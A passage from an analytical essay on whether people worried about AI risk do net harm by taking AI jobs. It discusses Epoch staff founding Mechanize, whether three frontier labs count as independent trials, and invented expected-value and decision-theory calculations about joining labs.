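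That accusation assumes he had once been on her side, which is doubtful. Barnett had argued publicly against the usual case for AI risk for some time. Jaime Sevilla, who also co-founded Epoch and still runs it, said he started it to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and that he became more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. When critics said the company's work would destroy the world, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the safety community had no standard argument for them to answer. They don't seem to be building AI despite fearing it.

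Mechanize is better evidence about funding. Much of Epoch's money came from donors who worried about AI, and one commenter noted that in early 2023 Epoch was raising enough to last until September 2025. Its staff's views could change a good deal in that time, and donors had no say once they had paid. The donors got the research they paid for, and people who warn about AI have relied on it heavily. But their money also helped three people build the expertise and reputation they used to start Mechanize, an AI company.

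In August 2026, Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google wanted to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Mechanize had about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported, citing Business Insider, that Google had completed the hiring deal. It also reported that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him as working at Google DeepMind since August.

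These three are a small minority of Epoch's former staff, but they may have had more effect on AI capabilities than all the others have had in any area.

### The average recruit and the next one

Suppose that 1,000 safety-motivated recruits together brought dangerous AI forward by two years, an average of about 18 hours each. The number of recruits is invented, and two years is the low end of the range that one of Ngo's critics suggested as an upper limit. If ten founders and inventors account for 20 of the 24 months, then each of those ten brought dangerous AI forward by two months and each of the other 990 by about three hours, so no recruit had the average effect.

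The next recruit will probably be one of the 990. The founders entered a small field with few believers, while someone who starts in 2027 will join an industry where companies are already racing. Multiplying the past average by the number of new recruits would therefore overstate the harm they are likely to do.

The ten are still relevant to a newcomer, because people don't know at the start of a career whether they will found something, and safety programs look for people who might. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception, wouldn't exist without MATS. A top graduate of another program might found a frontier AI company like Anthropic.

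Surveys can't rule out that a rare recruit will have an effect as large as a founder's. If one recruit in 1,000 does, a sample of 72 has a 93 percent chance of including no such person, and even the 647 profiles have just over a 50 percent chance of including none. If a sample did include one, the analyst might not recognize them, because the important part of their career could still be ten years away.

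A member of MATS's staff has argued that the program would do good even if far more of its alumni went into capabilities. They think one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 typical new capabilities researchers, though they say a figure of ten "isn't crazy". With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, the ratio of 100 leaves an enormous margin, which would easily cover even the founder in the example above, who speeds up AI as much as 500 ordinary recruits. But if a safety researcher made up for only one capabilities researcher, a program with 500 alumni would have 444 people on one side and 56 on the other, and a single founder among the 56 would make the total negative. The reassuring result depends almost entirely on the ratio of 100, and the staff member didn't show how they derived it.

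### Three labs that don't make three trials

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can look like three separate attempts to build AI carefully that each ended in a race. If so, they would be strong evidence of how a fourth attempt would end.

Yet the three shared backers, staff and ideas. *What just happened?* describes three proposals for supervising advanced AI that were circulating around 2018, from Christiano and Irving at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind, and suggests they may have amounted to the same idea.

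How much the record should change someone's mind depends on how independent the labs are. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views: that labs with safety-minded founders end up racing 90 percent of the time, and that they do so half the time. If three independent labs all raced, this person should become about 85 percent confident in the first view. If the three are so closely related that they count as a single trial, the figure is only 64 percent. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since Anthropic's leaders knew what had happened at OpenAI and could have chosen differently.

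People also study these labs because they became so powerful, which can leave out other organizations that safety-motivated recruits founded. These include METR, the Alignment Research Center and Apollo Research, and none has joined the race. Whether they belong in the count depends on what the next person is considering. They are good evidence that starting an organization out of fear of AI needn't lead to building it, but since they never tried to train a frontier model, they are no evidence that a lab which does can stay out of a race.

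### A sum whose sign can flip

A recruit using this record has to weigh a small chance of doing great harm against a larger chance of doing some good. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a newcomer who joins a lab's safety team has a 20 percent chance of doing research that brings adequate safety methods forward by ten days. They also have a 1 percent chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by 100 days, by helping to start a rival lab or inventing something that every lab copies. If a day gained on safety is worth as much as a day lost to acceleration, the expected gain is 0.20 × 10, or 2 days, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or 1 day. Taking the job would then have a net expected benefit of one day, and the benefit would stay positive as long as the chance of the large acceleration was below 2 percent.

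So far the newcomer has taken credit and blame for everything. Suppose that the next candidate for the job would have done 80 percent of the same safety work, so that only 20 percent of the gain depends on this newcomer. Suppose too that other people would soon have caused half of the acceleration. If p is the chance of the large acceleration, the expected effect in days is

0.20 × 10 × s − p × 100 × c

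where s is the share of the safety gain that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and c is the same share of the acceleration. The effect changes sign at p = 2s / (100c). The table shows what happens when the newcomer adjusts one side, both or neither.

| What the newcomer adjusts for | Expected effect if p is 1% | Value of p at which the sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.0 day | 2% |
| Only the harm | +1.5 days | 4% |
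| Only the benefit | −0.6 days | 0.4% |
| Both | −0.1 days | 0.8% |

Adjusting only the harm makes the job look best, and adjusting only the benefit makes it look worst. Applying the same standard to both makes the job very slightly harmful.

That last result is easily reversed, since the job would come out slightly ahead again if the safety gain were 13 days instead of ten. Nobody can estimate the value of one person's future research to within three days, or tell whether their chance of changing the industry is 0.8 percent or 2 percent. The example also gives every day the same value, while Christiano thinks a day of safety work close to the danger is worth many earlier ones. It also leaves out the ordinary help that almost any good employee gives a company.

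### Does one more person still matter?

That ordinary help may now be tiny. An expert quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add one part in 6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year of that person's work brings AI forward by about an hour and a half. The field and its funding have grown since then, which would make the figure smaller still. The expert thought that what a safety-minded person could learn and later influence would likely be worth much more, but added that the argument doesn't apply to large labs or funders.

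A crowded field reduces the benefit of joining as well as the harm. Somebody who takes a capabilities job at Anthropic to gain influence would be one of about 5,300 employees. If the company has so many engineers that one more makes no difference to its models, one more also makes little difference to its decisions. A person can consistently believe they would have little effect on either, but they can't use the size of the industry to excuse the harm and then ignore it when they describe their influence.

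This objection applies less to safety research, because far fewer people do it. If there are 1,000 safety researchers, and their progress is also proportional to their number, one more brings safety forward by almost nine hours for every year of work. That is six times the acceleration from one more capabilities researcher. But the gain may be smaller inside the labs, as Irving argues. One essay addressed to software engineers goes further, arguing that an extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much even if they resist the company's incentives, and that a binding agreement might give the company ownership of any discovery they make.

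There are also reasons to doubt that labs can easily replace the people they hire. 80,000 Hours notes that a company that offers someone a job has judged that they would do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs need more talent than they can find. Google's reported price for the Mechanize deal comes to about $43 million for each of the startup's employees. Companies don't usually pay that much for people they could replace in a few weeks, though some of the money would have paid for technology, and Mechanize's staff were not typical.

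In the job-board dispute, one commenter took the other side, arguing that there were so many talented machine learning researchers that OpenAI would fill its jobs whatever 80,000 Hours did, and that it was better to fill them with people who cared about safety. Another participant expected a person who joined OpenAI to do slight harm on balance, but thought the effect was realistically close to zero because somebody else would otherwise take the job. They agreed about how replaceable the recruit was but disagreed about whether a worried employee could achieve anything at OpenAI, which can't be settled by counting the available researchers.

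### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Many people may be reasoning that one more capabilities researcher hardly matters. If 500 of them take capabilities jobs for that reason, and each brings AI forward by an hour and a half for every year they work, together they bring it forward by about a month a year.

Some philosophers and safety researchers think each of the 500 should treat the whole month as the result of their choice. Suppose two copies of a program, in separate rooms, must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. They run the same code, so they will do the same thing. If one copy betrays the other because it expects to gain whatever the other does, both will betray and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Under functional decision theory, the program should instead choose the answer that would be best for its code to give wherever the code is running. If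 people who share the same worries and read the same essays are enough like those copies, a recruit should ask what would happen if everybody in their position took the job.

Jaan Tallinn conceded this point about his investment in Anthropic. He said he was open to improving his policy if critics took into account how easily the founders could raise money elsewhere.

If Wei Dai is right that people's decisions are barely linked in this way, following the theory leads them to the same choices as ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning. Another skeptic went further and guessed that the people anyone really chooses for are "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". Two investors may both fear AI and still differ in how much risk they accept, how they feel about money, and whom they trust, so one could change their mind without the other doing so.

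The skeptics are probably right about strangers, but choosing for a group doesn't always require an exotic theory. 80,000 Hours influences thousands of readers at once. A funder with a standing policy or a famous researcher whose move others copy also influences many people, so in all three cases the group's effect is a result of the influencer's own actions.

The argument also favors staying out less reliably than people tend to assume. If 500 recruits each do slight harm and the effects simply add up, the group does 500 times as much harm, and the answer is the same for the group as for one person. The answers differ when a lab can replace one recruit but not all of them. In the invented example, a lab could get 80 percent of the newcomer's safety work from the next candidate, who probably also worries about AI. If every such candidate refused, the lab might get only 20 percent of it, so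 the share that depends on the choice would rise from 20 percent to 80 percent. The share of the acceleration that depends on the choice would also rise, say from 50 percent to 90 percent. The expected effect per recruit would then change from −0.1 days to +0.7 days, which favors taking the job.

The expected effect can easily turn negative again. If all the worried people stayed away, there might be no rival labs for a new one to provoke. Similarly, in 2022, three teams together could have delayed the chatbot race much longer than any of them could alone. If the large acceleration is 200 days for the group instead of 100, the expected effect is −0.2 days. A person who chooses for everyone therefore still has to know how much safety work and how much of the race would disappear if they all stayed away, and the same unknowns made the individual choice hard.

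### A comparison with malaria

Other attempts to do good have unpredictable effects too. A donor who pays for insecticide-treated bed nets can't know what the children who survive will do, how a larger population will affect their country's economy, or how soon mosquitoes will become resistant to the insecticide. But randomized trials have shown that the nets reduce malaria and save children's lives. The donor knows that the most direct effect is good and is uncertain mostly about later ones.

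In AI, people disagree even about the direct effect, because the same alignment work can make a model both safer and more valuable to a company competing to build advanced AI. No trial has measured which matters more. Researchers could test bed nets by giving them to some villages before others and counting the deaths, but nobody can rerun the last fifteen years without DeepMind for comparison.

MATS could run a smaller trial by choosing at random among applicants who only just qualify, then following both the accepted and rejected applicants for ten years. This would show whether the program moves people into safety work who would otherwise have done something else, and how many of them later move to capabilities. Only an unusually large trial would include even one future founder, and even that couldn't show whether the career changes had made the world safer.
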